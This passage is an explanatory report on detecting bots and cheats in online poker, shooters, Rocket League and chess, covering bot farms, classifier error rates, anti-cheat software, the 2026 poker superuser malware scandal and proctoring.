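Under this arrangement, the farms did not need to share a device, an address or a bank account. Their shared strategy linked them, so comparing how accounts play is more useful against a franchise than any hardware check. Sites began removing bots as customers complained, but the makers adapted each time. They later gave up the franchise and sold the program to anyone who wanted it.

The size of BF Corp's business is hard to estimate. Chellel estimated that poker sites earn about $3 billion a year and that players bet perhaps $100 billion or more, but these figures cover the whole market. Parts of the story also rely on the makers' own claims. Three of them met Chellel in Armenia after months of persuasion and told him that they wanted a higher public profile and hoped to be part of the solution, but they also had a new business to promote. The competition results are easier to trust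 because the makers' rivals witnessed them.

### Why an operator might want bots

That new business, Deeplay, sells bots to the companies that run the games. Chellel found that some organisers, particularly poker clubs (private groups that set up their own games), were inviting bots to play because customers who log on at a quiet hour and find nobody to play will leave. Bots can keep a game going around the clock, and people in the trade call them liquidity bots. Bloomberg's podcast also mentions poker sites recruiting them, but Chellel describes mostly clubs and did not name the customers, so this is not evidence that the largest sites buy bots.

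A site's financial interest in removing bots depends on who keeps the money that hobbyists lose. If a hobbyist deposits $100 and plays with a big blind of 25 cents, the deposit is worth 400 big blinds. If the hobbyist pays 10 big blinds in rake per 100 hands and loses another 10 to human opponents, the money lasts 2,000 hands and the site collects $50 in rake from the deposit. Against bots that win 30 big blinds per 100 hands, with the same rake, the money lasts 1,000 hands and the site collects $25. The bots pay rake too, but their owners withdraw what is left.

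An established site with many hobbyists has good reason to remove other people's bots, but a new club that has no customers late at night may not. An operator that runs its own bots makes the most money in the short term, since it keeps both the rake and the bots' winnings. It also deals the cards, so customers would have to trust that the bots cannot see their hands.

Bots harm the site later, when hobbyists stop depositing money. Some were already leaving by 2024 because they were tired of losing, according to Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), a summary of Chellel's article. Chellel told Bloomberg that bots had badly hurt people's enjoyment of the game. Yet most of the players he asked knew about bots and were not worried, according to *Top Stories of 2024 #3*. A site that does little about bots loses little as long as its customers stay. Deeplay's founders now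 propose matching customers with opponents of similar ability, as a tennis club would, so that newcomers do not face professionals. That might keep hobbyists longer, but they still would not know whether an opponent is human.

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16* allows an operator to use programs to play against its customers if it informs them clearly, with a notice on the home page where there is room. An operator that bans such software must take measures to deter, prevent and detect its use. On sites the Commission does not regulate, customers may have no way to find out whether the operator is playing against them.

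### What happens to the money

When a site bans a bot or an assisted player, it usually still holds some of that player's money. Card Player reported GGPoker's September 2020 announcement that it had banned 40 accounts, warned another 40 and returned nearly $1.2 million to the victims. GGPoker did not name the players. Ali Imsirovic, a leading tournament professional, admitted in 2023 to playing on several accounts and said GGPoker had seized $320,000 from him. In *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling*, an older article republished by Stop Predatory Gambling in 2012, a PokerStars security manager said the site also confiscated bots' winnings.

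Confiscation recovers only what is still in the account. If a bot has won $50,000 and its owner has withdrawn $40,000, the victims can get back at most 20% of their losses unless the site adds money. A site that kept the confiscated money would profit from every account it flagged, including those flagged by mistake. Returning the money to opponents removes that incentive. British operators have to publish their policy on recovered funds, but the Gambling Commission's standard does not require them to give the money to the victims.

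In June 2025 a player complained that he had spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots on the site WPT Global. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) reports that the site eventually banned many of the accounts but did not reimburse his losses. It paid him a reward of about $3.85 per bot, or about $500 in total.

Sites differed just as plainly in their responses to a scandal in autumn 2026 that involved no bots. Attackers had used software to view opponents' screens and see their cards. One victim estimated that he had lost $60,000 in 15 minutes. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that two sites received warnings about one of the accounts, and that one of them banned it, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. Americas Cardroom refused to give refunds, according to *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026).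 *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how GGPoker responded to the wider problem of outside software that October by banning third-party tools and adding new anomaly detection.

By far the largest accusation of that year concerned QQPK, a site licensed in Anjouan, in the Comoros. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports that an anonymous analyst listed 11,469 accounts as suspected bots and estimated that bots played more than 70% of the hands in a sample of 24 million. The site banned accounts and set aside $300,000, or about $26 for each account on the list. Its response makes it likely that many of the listed accounts were bots, but it does not confirm the 70% estimate or show how many accounts were wrongly listed. If one in twenty was, the list accuses more than 570 honest players.

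## Finding bots in real-time video games

A poker player makes at most a few decisions a minute, whereas Counter-Strike 2, a team shooter, updates the match 64 times a second. At each update, or tick, the server tracks where every player stands, where they are looking and whether they are firing. Investigators compare an account's movements with what human eyes and hands can do, because no program can identify the best action at every tick the way Stockfish can for a chess position.

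People take about 200 milliseconds to react, and as they aim, their hands speed up and slow down, and often overshoot the target and then correct. A program has none of these traits unless its developer adds them. Investigators need many very fast shots as evidence because one proves little, since the player may have guessed where an opponent would appear and network delays make the timing imprecise.

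Video game publishers also have an advantage over a browser-based chess site. Players install the publisher's client, and the publisher can add anti-cheat software that inspects the client and other programs on the device.

### Where cheating programs get their information

| Program | Source of information | Defences | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that reads the game's memory | Positions and speeds that the client stores | Anti-cheat software; a server that withholds hidden positions | Cheats can tamper with software on their own machine |
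| Bot that reads the screen | The picture a person sees | Decoys in the picture; analysis of inputs and movement | A program on a second device may leave no trace on the first |
| Aim assistance | Memory or screen | The same defences, with the analysis centred on each kill | The person's own play surrounds the assisted moments |

Withholding opponents' positions works well in shooters. If the server sends an opponent's position only when the player could see that opponent, a program that reads the game's memory cannot find people behind walls. The method would help little in Rocket League, where the ball and the cars are in the open.

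Bots and aids that read the screen are a growing problem. Kicevski (2026), in *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats*, reports that the game's publisher announced bans for such programs in November 2026. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) tests decoy targets as a defence in shooters. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, judges whether a player's aim reacts abnormally to each decoy. The system flags the player only after a minimum number of abnormal reactions in one match. When tested in a real game with minimums between two and five, it identified the cheats without flagging any honest player.

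### Rocket League's countermeasures

Psyonix, the developer of Rocket League, first told PC Gamer that "a small number of players" were using the Nexto bot in ranked matches and that it was looking for solutions. In its January 2023 statement, which GoNintendo reprinted, it said its first ban wave should cover the vast majority of accounts that had used bots since late 2022. Players could not check that estimate, because Psyonix could only ban accounts it had identified. Psyonix also restored "Cheating" as a reason for reporting a player and promised more anti-cheat functions. It explained its earlier silence as a policy of "withholding comments until we are ready to take action."

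The bots continued to improve. In *Vatira calls for action*, Marsh describes bots that had mastered dribbling and difficult aerial moves, and says most of the accounts were in the top ranks. A strong bot keeps winning until it meets opponents at its own level, where there are few human players. A small number of bots can therefore spoil a large share of professionals' practice matches.

Insider Gaming's *Vatira Pleads for Rocket League Bot Fixes After Epic Games Layoffs* reports that professionals had begun arranging matches through private chat servers to avoid bots. They also faced attacks that flooded connections with traffic until players dropped out and lost. Psyonix's product manager told Vatira that the studio was "continuously running ban waves," but Vatira answered that players had been seeing the same pattern for months, if not years.

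On 28 April 2026, more than three years after the first ban wave, Psyonix made Easy Anti-Cheat (EAC), software from its owner Epic Games, compulsory for online play on PC. According to the announcement (Rocket League, 2026), EAC analyses behaviour, searches for cheats and flags people who return after a ban. If it detects a violation during a match, it cancels the match and leaves the players' ratings unchanged. Psyonix also said it was running ban waves more often and would release a "significantly more accurate" bot detector that quarter.

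Honest players lost the use of community modifications, or mods, in online play. Many mods read or change the running game, much as bots do, so software that blocks one tends to block the other. *Rocket League Updates After EAC* says the introduction of EAC broke almost every mod overnight. Psyonix built some popular mod features into the game, including a display of players' ratings and randomised training shots, and gave broadcasters an official way to extract match data. Players can still turn EAC off and use mods for training, offline matches and games on a local network.

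There were technical problems too. In *Why am I experiencing crashes, latency and launch issues*, Epic Games acknowledged all three after the EAC update. Rocket League's 4 August patch notes describe a fix for a bug in which the EAC window appeared briefly and the game failed to start. In October, the game's known issues still included some third-party controllers not working on PC with EAC on.

Evidence of the benefit is weaker. The esports organisation Dignitas wrote that results had been positive and that players no longer worried about bots in high-level ranked matches, but it gave no figures. The promised detector does not appear in the August patch notes or in Rocket League's notes of 9 June. Psyonix may have installed it on its servers without an announcement, since publicity would help bot makers. Comparing the share of top-ranked matches with a confirmed bot before and after 28 April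 would be a better test of the whole effort, provided it included matches against console players, whom the PC requirement does not cover.

### How a classifier judges movement

A movement-based detector starts with a recording of the match. Many shooters save one automatically, and the publisher can analyse it on its own servers, where players cannot tamper with it.

The raw data show little, because players aim in every direction on every part of the map. Researchers therefore calculate features, which are quantities that describe the movement regardless of where it happened. Suppose a player is aiming 20 degrees to one side of an opponent. In the next four readings, the gap might be 11, 3, −1 and 0 degrees. The aim moves 9, 8 and then 4 degrees, which takes it 1 degree past the target, and then it moves back. A crude aiming aid might go from 20 to 0 in one reading and stay there. Features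 such as speed, acceleration and changes of direction capture this difference.

Researchers then train a classifier on many examples from known cheats and honest players. It learns which combinations of features separate the two groups and scores each new recording. Someone has to set the score at which the system flags a player, and in most proposals a human reviewer watches the flagged moments before any ban.

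*XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) presents a detection system for Counter-Strike 2. It uses the vertical and horizontal angles of a player's aim in the 96 ticks (about a second and a half) around each kill. One stage scores each kill, and another combines the scores for the match. The system shows the reviewer which moments and features raised the score.

Analyzing players' aim can identify some who use a program only to see opponents through walls. Their aim is often suspiciously still before a fight because they already know where the opponent will appear and are waiting. An honest player would usually be scanning for opponents.

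Publishers can also detect bots using features unrelated to aim. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) includes movement and grenade use, on the theory that people with automatic aim neglect the rest of the game. This could help against careless cheats, but a skilled player with the same aid might still use grenades well.

### What recent studies found

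*AntiCheatPT* (Loo, Luzkov and Burelli, 2025) uses 90,707 kills extracted from 795 Counter-Strike 2 matches. Its classifier received 44 measurements at each of 256 ticks, or four seconds of play. It flagged 63% of kills by cheaters and 3.2% of kills by honest players. These rates are for single kills, so Loo and colleagues advise judging several kills before accusing anyone.

The binomial formula shows how much this helps. If each of $n$ kills has probability $p$ of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least $T$ flags is

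$$P = \sum_{k=T}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

In a match with 15 kills, an honest player has a 39% chance of at least one flagged kill, but only about a 0.1% chance of four or more. A cheater who uses the aid for every kill would almost certainly reach four flagged kills. One who uses it for only five of the 15 would reach four about half the time.

The independence assumption probably understates the false positive rate for a match, because an honest player with an unusual way of aiming will look unusual on many kills. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* makes the same assumption for its decoys.

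Zhang and colleagues tested their system on a larger group, with recordings from a commercial platform called 5EPlay. The data cover 2,903 matches, 350 cheats and 5,136 honest players, and people checked all the labels by hand. The paper reports an average recall of 88.4% and a false positive rate of 5.9%. Both figures are averages over cheats and honest players, weighted by group size, so they do not measure the share of cheats caught (power) or the share of honest players wrongly flagged. The recall equals the overall accuracy in every test, and the false positive rate equals one minus the weighted precision (precision is normally the share of flags that are correct).

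The published figures for the main test are consistent with the system catching about 96 of 127 cheats, a power of 76%, and flagging about 178 of 1,754 honest players, a false positive rate of 10%. About two-thirds of the flagged players would then be honest. Across the six ways Zhang and colleagues divided their data, false positive rates calculated the same way were between 8% and 13%. Power ranged from 30% to 94%, so the result depended heavily on which matches the system learned from.

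| Study | What the system judged | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loo and colleagues | One kill | 3.2% | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | One player in one match | About 10% | About 76% |
| Dhinge and colleagues | A sequence of 128 ticks | 0.97% | Depends on the share of cheats in the test |

Zhang and colleagues report that 5EPlay's own system had a power of 47.5% and a false positive rate of 10.1%. If these terms have their usual meanings, the new system would catch more cheats but flag about as many honest players, whereas the paper claims a 1.7-fold reduction in false positives.

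Dhinge and colleagues chose a neural network for its low false positive rate, although a simpler method, a decision tree, was more accurate overall. The network classified 88.6% of examples correctly. The tree, which sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no rules, classified 96.2% correctly but flagged 2.68% of honest examples as cheating. In a test with equal numbers of honest and cheating examples, these figures would mean that the network catches 78% of the cheating examples and the tree 95%. For every million honest examples, the network makes about 17,000 fewer false accusations than the tree.

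Cheaters can also make their aid behave more like a person. Zhang and colleagues found 22 cheaters whose movement was within 10% of the honest average on at least one feature, and the system caught 18 of them. This is encouraging, but these players had not tailored their cheating to evade this particular system. Zhang and colleagues argue that perfect imitation would remove the benefit of cheating, but a weak player could still gain a great deal, as with human-like chess programs.

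### A 0.1% error rate over a million matches

A false positive rate of 0.1% would be far lower than any in these studies, but the mistakes would still add up over millions of matches.

EA, the publisher of the shooter Battlefield 6, reports the share of matches in which at least one cheat affected play. The count includes suspected cheaters whom EA lacks the evidence to ban. The reported share rose from 2.39% at the start of April 2026 to 4.68% at the end (EA, 2026), and a later EA report put it between 5.09% and 5.52% in June. Cheating may have increased, but EA says it keeps adding and updating the signals behind the figure, so better detection could explain part of the rise. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* complains that players have to take such figures on trust.

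Suppose that 5% of matches contain a cheat, that cheats are scattered at random and that a detector has a power of 60%. The results for a million matches depend on the size of each match:

| In a million matches | 10 players each | 64 players each |
|---|---|---|
| Players checked, counting each match separately | 10 million | 64 million |
| Cheats among them | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Flags on cheats | 31,000 | 31,000 |
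| Flags on honest players | 9,900 | 64,000 |
| Honest share of all flags | 24% | 68% |

Both games have the same number of cheaters, but the larger game has many more honest players to flag by mistake. A publisher's announcement that 5% of its matches contain a cheater therefore doesn't give the base rate among players.

As in chess, repeated testing makes a false flag more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest matches and its errors are independent, an honest player who plays 500 matches a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors are not independent, the detector flags fewer honest players but flags the same ones repeatedly.

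5EPlay handles up to 150,000 matches a day, or about a million a week. With ten players per match, its reviewers would receive about 41,000 flags a week under these assumptions. Spending five minutes on each would occupy about 85 people full-time. Sending reviewers only the accounts with several flags would reduce the work but would leave some cheaters in play for longer.

Human reviewers can correct many of a detection system's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked four experienced reviewers to judge six players, including two honest players whom the system had wrongly flagged. The reviewers got 23 of the 24 verdicts right. The one error was about an honest player, and the reviewer who made it did not have the system's explanation. But the study included only two honest players, so it is weak evidence of how often tired reviewers would make mistakes across thousands of cases.

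Human review can itself cause errors. yasimas (2026), in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*, reports that a streamer who had reported a cheater in the shooter WARDOGS was permanently banned because a human moderator mixed up the players. The game combines AI detection with human review. The developer quickly reversed the ban.

Automatic systems can also fail in ways that an average error rate hides. In September 2026, Call of Duty's anti-cheat team admitted mistakenly banning the professional player FormaL during a public test. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, reports that the team blamed "a unique overlap between separate detections." The team quickly reversed the ban, but Parreno asks whether a player without an audience would have received the same treatment.

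To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest players, a publisher needs to test it on about 3,000 of them without a single error. If the detector makes no mistakes on only 1,000 honest players, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The test should include professionals and people with unusual equipment, who are the most likely to look abnormal.

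### Why publishers delay bans

If a publisher bans accounts as soon as it detects a cheat, the cheat's maker can change one part of the program, try again and learn what the publisher noticed. In a ban wave, the publisher collects detected accounts over days or weeks and bans them together. This makes it harder for the maker to work out what was detected, because many things could have caused the bans and customers may have been using several versions of the program.

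An account that plays ten matches a day and waits two weeks for the next ban wave spoils another 140 matches. In *Battlefield 6* (2026), EA acknowledges that cheats affect more players while they wait. It now bans a flagged account at once, instead of waiting for the next wave, if the account reaches certain combinations of matches played, reports and game statistics. EA says this has shortened the average time to a ban, but gives no figures.

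These thresholds limit the damage from the most active cheats while keeping some uncertainty about what EA detected. They also allow player reports to bring a ban forward. This is reasonable if the original detection is reliable, but a popular streamer with many hostile viewers could draw many reports without having done anything wrong.

Cancelling a Rocket League match, by contrast, protects opponents immediately but also shows a bot's operator that the software has detected something. Psyonix can limit what operators learn by using its most valuable detection methods only for ban waves. It did not say in its announcement which methods trigger a cancellation.

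The timing of bans matters even when penalties are severe. GamerHeadlines' *Brawlhalla Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) reports that the developer of Brawlhalla, a fighting game, confirmed permanent bans for bot users in October 2026 and warned of legal risks for cheat makers. But an operator who can easily open another account loses little from a permanent ban.

### Objections to software with deep access

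Some anti-cheat software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every program on the machine, including cheats that hide from ordinary software. But players who install it have to trust a game company with access to everything else on the computer, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the software may gain the same access.

*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) compares four of these products with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) summarises the finding that two of them, FACEIT AC and Riot's Vanguard, clearly resembled rootkits. Both started when the computer did, protected themselves aggressively, scanned other programs widely and continuously logged the identity of the hardware. The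 summary does not place EAC, the product Rocket League uses, in that group. Dignitas notes that Vanguard runs all the time and EAC does not.

Privacy law may also limit what the software can do. Alangari and Alharbi describe a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that scanning outside the game's own process, such as by taking screenshots or examining other programs, generally requires informed consent under European rules. He found that most games' privacy policies mention such scanning only vaguely. A player who accepts a line about detecting "unauthorized third-party software" may not realise that the software can look at unrelated programs.

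The best argument for kernel access is that it makes cheating harder. Alangari and Alharbi report a study that tried a range of attacks on 11 popular games. Only Valorant, which uses Vanguard, and Fortnite, which combines EAC with another product, consistently blocked or detected most of them. Both games also analyse play on their servers, so the kernel software may not be the only reason. Games that relied on ordinary software or server statistics alone failed to stop many of the deeper attacks.

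Publishers have answered some of the objections by limiting when the software applies. Psyonix lets players turn EAC off for offline play and supports Linux and the Steam Deck, a handheld computer. EA has not yet enforced two more Windows security requirements for Battlefield 6. It says it may impose them only on suspicious accounts, in ranked modes or at official tournaments, to avoid harming legitimate players. These measures reduce the number of people affected, but ranked players still have to accept the software.

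The alternative is to rely more on recordings of play, which don't require deep access to anyone's computer. Loo and colleagues recommend this for companies that avoid kernel software, such as Valve, the publisher of Counter-Strike 2. In a sample from matches with at least one banned player, Valve's existing system had banned only 24.7% of the players whom Loo and colleagues judged to be cheating, although some of the others may have been due to be banned in the next wave.

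## Controlling outside software, devices and identity

A player's moves often look suspicious without proving that the player cheated. Chess and poker organisers can then check the programs on the player's device, watch the player during the game and verify who is playing. They first have to tell players which programs are forbidden. This takes some care in poker, because many honest professionals run several programs alongside the game.

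### Which poker tools are allowed

A professional online poker player may play ten tables at once. Table-management programs arrange the windows and let the player bet with keyboard shortcuts. A heads-up display (HUD) uses a record of past hands to show statistics about each opponent, such as how often that opponent folds to a bet. Solvers and calculators help the player choose an action.

The line between information and advice is blurry. Suppose a player must pay 50 chips to win a pot of 100. Calling breaks even if the player wins $50/(100+50)$, or one time in three. A program that displays this pot-odds figure only saves the player some arithmetic. But if a second program calculates that the player's hand will win 40% of the time, the player can see that calling is profitable. HUD statistics also come close to advice. If they show that an opponent folds to 70% of pot-sized bets, a bluff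 of that size earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ of the pot on average, even if it loses every time the opponent calls.

PartyPoker, a large poker site, allows approved programs to display facts about the current hand but not statistics about opponents. Jurojin Poker's *Does PartyPoker Allow HUDs in 2026?* (2026), a promotional article by the maker of one approved program, presents this rule as protecting casual players from professionals with large databases. GGPoker used to tolerate some tools that did not affect play. Walsh's *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (2026) reports the site's announcement on 15 October 2026 that no outside poker software could run alongside its client.

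| What the program does | Examples | PartyPoker | GGPoker's new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges poker tables | Jurojin, IntuitiveTables | Allowed if approved | Banned |
| Shows pot odds and other facts about the current hand | Jurojin | Allowed if approved | Banned |
| Shows opponents' past statistics | PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note | Banned | Banned |
| Calculates winning chances | Equilab | Banned while the client is running | Banned while the client is running |

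*GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026) reports that GGPoker still allows general window managers, which can move any program's windows but don't read the game.

A ban on all poker tools is simpler to enforce than PartyPoker's rule because an investigator who finds an overlay does not have to work out whether it showed pot odds or recommended a call. But the ban also deprives honest players of records and statistics that can help expose cheating. The early bot hunter found three nearly identical accounts by comparing statistics, and a victim's own playing records helped uncover the attack that led to GGPoker's ban.

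### How a software update exposed players' cards

That attack was the card-viewing scandal of autumn 2026, which involved no bots. Poker players call a cheat who can see opponents' cards a superuser.

On 25 September 2026, a professional called Alex had a database problem while studying his statistics. An AI assistant working on something else found MeshAgent on his computer, a program that lets another person watch the screen and control the machine. In *The cheat in the car*, a column based on an investigation by Wired, O'Sullivan (2026) says Alex then reconstructed eleven sessions in which someone had apparently spied on him, and that the same opponent was present in ten of them.

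High-stakes players often meet the same people, so the overlap could be less striking than it looks. If the opponent normally played in half of Alex's sessions, they would appear in at least ten of eleven by chance about once in 170 times. Alex also had the spying program on his computer, which makes his case stronger than that probability alone would.

Tupikova (2026) reports in *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards* that the attacker reached players through their own table-management tools, not through the poker sites. Jurojin's makers said somebody had intermittently replaced the updates sent to one group of users, and that some of the replacements contained a remote-access tool. Sofen (2026), in *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*, quotes the company as calling this a targeted operation by a known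 cheat. IntuitiveTables also spread the malware after the attacker got into its developer's computer. In one of the two programs, O'Sullivan writes, the malicious code checked the player's name against a list of targets and affected only the players on it, so most users had nothing unusual to notice.

The dates and scale of the tampering are still uncertain. Jurojin's first statement dated it from June 2025 to June 2026, while Miller's later report has it ending in January 2026. Sofen's *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?* (2026) reported that an anonymous security specialist who made the attack public traced it back to 2024 and counted about 30 victims. A month later, Udinmwen's *Hundreds of poker players may have lost millions to malware* (2026) gave a much higher number of victims. Wired's estimates of the losses ran from $1.5 million to $4 million. Its reporters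 withheld the suspect's name because nobody had brought charges, according to InternetUA's *Карти на стіл. Сотні гравців в онлайн-покер стали жертвами хакерської атаки* (2026).

PartyPoker had approved both of the compromised tools. A site can review what a program is meant to do, but its approval is weak evidence that an update released months later is safe. Jurojin's promotional article, published in July 2026, advised players to download software from legitimate sources, though the targeted Jurojin users had received the malware through the program's own updates.

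The attack also left evidence in a different place than bot use does. A site that suspects someone of running a bot searches that person's device. In this attack, the incriminating program was on the victims' computers, and the cheater's own poker client could have been normal.

### What GGPoker's ban can prevent

GGPoker named ten banned programs, including Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, and said the list was not complete. Many of them already did not work at its tables. Under the new rule, GGPoker's client will not run while any of these programs is open, even if the player is using the program on another site. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4* (2026) reports that from 1 December an automatic system looks for banned tools and warns the player. Anyone who ignores a warning risks a temporary suspension or a permanent ban.

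The ban would have only partly protected Alex. The tampered updates installed a separate remote-control program, and closing Jurojin before a game would not necessarily have closed it too. The ban helps mainly by discouraging players from installing such tools, which leaves attackers fewer ways into their computers.

Scanning for forbidden programs can also catch a bot, solver or advice tool on the machine that runs the game, if the client recognises it, but it cannot find a solver on a second computer. Honest players can use a second computer to protect themselves from the superuser attack. If they keep trackers for other sites on one machine and play on another, a compromised tracker has no access to the poker tables.

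Honest players need extra equipment or lose convenience as a result. Professionals who play on several sites at once can no longer run their usual trackers beside GGPoker. On 23 October, the company began adding table-management features to its own client to replace some of what they lost. The list also includes AutoHotkey, a general program for automating keystrokes, which some people with limited hand movement use to operate a computer. GGPoker also has a commercial interest in a rule that makes it harder to play at a competitor's tables at the same time, though the security problem is still real.

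No figures on warnings or bans were public by 5 December 2026, four days after enforcement was due to begin, so it is too early to judge the ban. A count of warnings alone would show little about whether the ban works, since most warned players may only have left a tracker open. GGPoker would also need to report how many warned players were using advice or automation at its tables, and how many were warned by mistake.

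### Hiding the screen and checking for impossible luck

GGPoker also announced measures that address the theft of cards more directly. Screen Guard is designed to keep the tables out of screenshots, recordings, screen sharing and remote-viewing programs. Connection Monitor alerts players to programs with suspicious connections. Another feature checks for signs that someone is redirecting the player's internet traffic. This check is relevant because, according to Jurojin, the attacker also ran fake copies of poker sites and tools.

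Walsh describes these features as optional, so a player whose own bot reads the screen can leave Screen Guard off. The feature can therefore protect players who fear being watched, but it does not prevent any of the four uses of game-playing programs. Even with it on, a camera pointed at the monitor could still capture the cards.

Making Screen Guard compulsory on GGPoker could hinder bots and advice tools that capture the screen of the computer they run on, but it would also interfere with streaming and live coaching. ACR Poker (also known as Americas Cardroom) accepted this kind of disruption when it banned virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one) and real-time screen sharing. It had found a small number of players using screen sharing to work together. Some of the players it warned had been using these tools for legitimate training.

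GGPoker's new win-rate alert analyzes the hands played, so it works regardless of what devices a player owns. Besides adding up winnings, it checks whether each decision was correct given the cards the opponent actually held. Honest players often fold the better hand or call with the worse one because they can't see the opponent's cards, while a superuser makes these mistakes far less often.

Suppose a strong honest player facing a bet in the last round makes the right choice 65% of the time, and a superuser does so 95% of the time. The difference per decision, $\Delta$, is 0.30 and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, is 0.48. The sample-size formula used for chess moves gives the number of decisions for an expected z-score of 5:

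$$n = \left(\frac{5 \times 0.48}{0.30}\right)^2 = 64$$

If such a decision comes up once in 20 hands, the test needs about 1,300 hands. Judging the same cheat from winnings alone would take 10,000 hands, even at an enormous win rate of 50 big blinds per 100 hands. But if the cheat uses the stolen information in only one decision out of ten, $\Delta$ falls to 0.03 and the test needs 6,400 decisions instead of 64.

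The alert is of little use against solvers. A solver has no access to the opponent's cards, so a player following its advice folds winning hands too. Sites need other methods to detect real-time assistance, such as matching solver look-ups to live hands.

There is some evidence that abnormal results can expose superusers. InternetUA reports that one site blocked the suspect's account for an unusually high win rate and an odd playing style before the malware became public. In December 2023, a forum post about another account's abnormal win rate led GGPoker to discover that a player had altered its client and could estimate his chances of winning a hand. Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines Superuser Breach* describes the security patches that followed.

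GGPoker says that its new alert identified known cheats when the company tested it on past cases. The test does not show how many honest players the alert would flag. Players also face decisions of very different difficulty. Someone who rarely plays weak cards may be right more often simply because the choices are easier, so GGPoker would have to compare that player with honest players in similar situations.

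Players can attempt a similar check on their own hands, since they know which cards an opponent should not have seen. After the scandal, the company AceGuardian released open-source code for detecting superusers, according to PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026). Public code makes accusations of cheating easier to verify, but a player who tests every opponent after a bad month will find some who look suspicious by chance.

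### Watching chess players with Proctor

Chess sites need to know whether a player is receiving moves from an engine, and a top player may need only one or two. Chess.com uses a program called Proctor, which monitors play in real time and supplements the site's statistical tests. Since early September 2025, everyone who enters Titled Tuesday, an online prize tournament for grandmasters and other titled players, has had to use it. Rozovsky (2025), in *Fair Play Update*, says that Chess.com also prepared Proctor for its other prize events.

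The requirement covers a tiny part of the site. Chess.com closed 123,000 accounts for fair-play violations in August 2025, and 16 of them belonged to titled players. But a cheat in a prize event takes money from other entrants, and cheating by strong players is harder to detect from their moves.

Rozovsky, who directs fair play at Chess.com, reported strong attendance at the first monitored events and was still waiting for players' opinions. He did not say how many cheats were caught with Proctor. That number would be hard to interpret, since a good monitoring system should deter cheating and might therefore catch very few people.

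Chess.com could instead check whether players' moves changed after it introduced Proctor. In a tournament with 500 honest players, about three should reach a z-score of 2.5 by chance. If ten players a week reached it before September 2025 and four a week did afterwards, Proctor would probably have reduced cheating. The site would have to check that the same kinds of players were still entering, because it introduced Proctor as part of wider changes to Titled Tuesday.

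How much cheating a proctoring system can stop depends on what it records. A screen recording and a list of running programs can expose a bot or an engine on the playing computer, even if the player uses it for only one move. They can't show a phone on the desk, so the organiser also needs a camera that covers the player's hands and surroundings, though something may still be out of view. A microphone could pick up spoken advice, but it could also record the conversations of other people in the home.

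Reviewers can also misread video. Suppose a player looked away from the screen in eight of the ten hardest positions. If the player looks away on 20% of all moves, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 13,000 times. But many people look away when they are thinking hard. If honest players do so in half of all difficult positions, the same result would happen about once in 18 times. A reviewer should compare difficult positions only with other difficult positions, and should judge the clips without knowing which moves matched the engine's top choices.

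Proctoring takes a lot of staff time even when the software is cheap. A three-hour event with 500 players produces 1,500 hours of recordings, and watching 5% of them would take one person about two working weeks. Chess.com hosts about 20 million games a day. If each lasted ten minutes, recording both players would produce nearly 7 million hours of video daily. Nobody could review that much, and few casual players would agree to be filmed at home for a ten-minute game.

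Compulsory monitoring also excludes people whose computers can't run the program or whose connections can't carry the video. An organiser can reduce the loss of privacy by announcing what it records, limiting who can watch and deleting recordings after the deadline for appeals. These limits don't weaken detection much, because an investigator rarely needs footage of players nobody suspects.

### Checking who is playing

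Bans do little to stop cheaters who can quickly open another account. TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that nearly 40% of the accounts Chess.com closes for cheating are no more than two weeks old. The median account is closed after 52 games, 17% fewer than in December 2024. Algorithms handle 85% of cases, leaving the harder ones to the site's 30-person fair-play team.

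Chess.com has considered making new accounts play mainly against each other at first. The site closes about 300 in every 100,000 monthly active accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 of those 100,000 accounts are new and that they include 120 of the 300. Separating the groups would lower the share of cheats among established players' opponents from 0.30% to 0.19%, but raise it among newcomers' opponents to 2.4%, eight times the average. Honest newcomers would also wait longer for a game, and some might conclude that the site is full of cheats and leave.

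Checking identity documents makes a ban harder to escape, and poker sites have a stronger reason to do it because they handle money. The check doesn't directly stop any of the four uses, because a verified person can still run a bot or consult a solver, on the same computer or another one. GeoComply's *Poker Integrity* correctly makes this point, but it also advertises software that inspects devices, so the company has an interest in stressing this limitation of identity checks.

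Identity checks make bot farms more expensive to run. If a bot earns $20 a day and is banned after 30 days, it brings in $600. The farm loses money only if each new account costs more than that. If the site cuts the average time to a ban to ten days, an account cost of $200 removes the profit. Faster detection and stricter identity checks therefore work better together.

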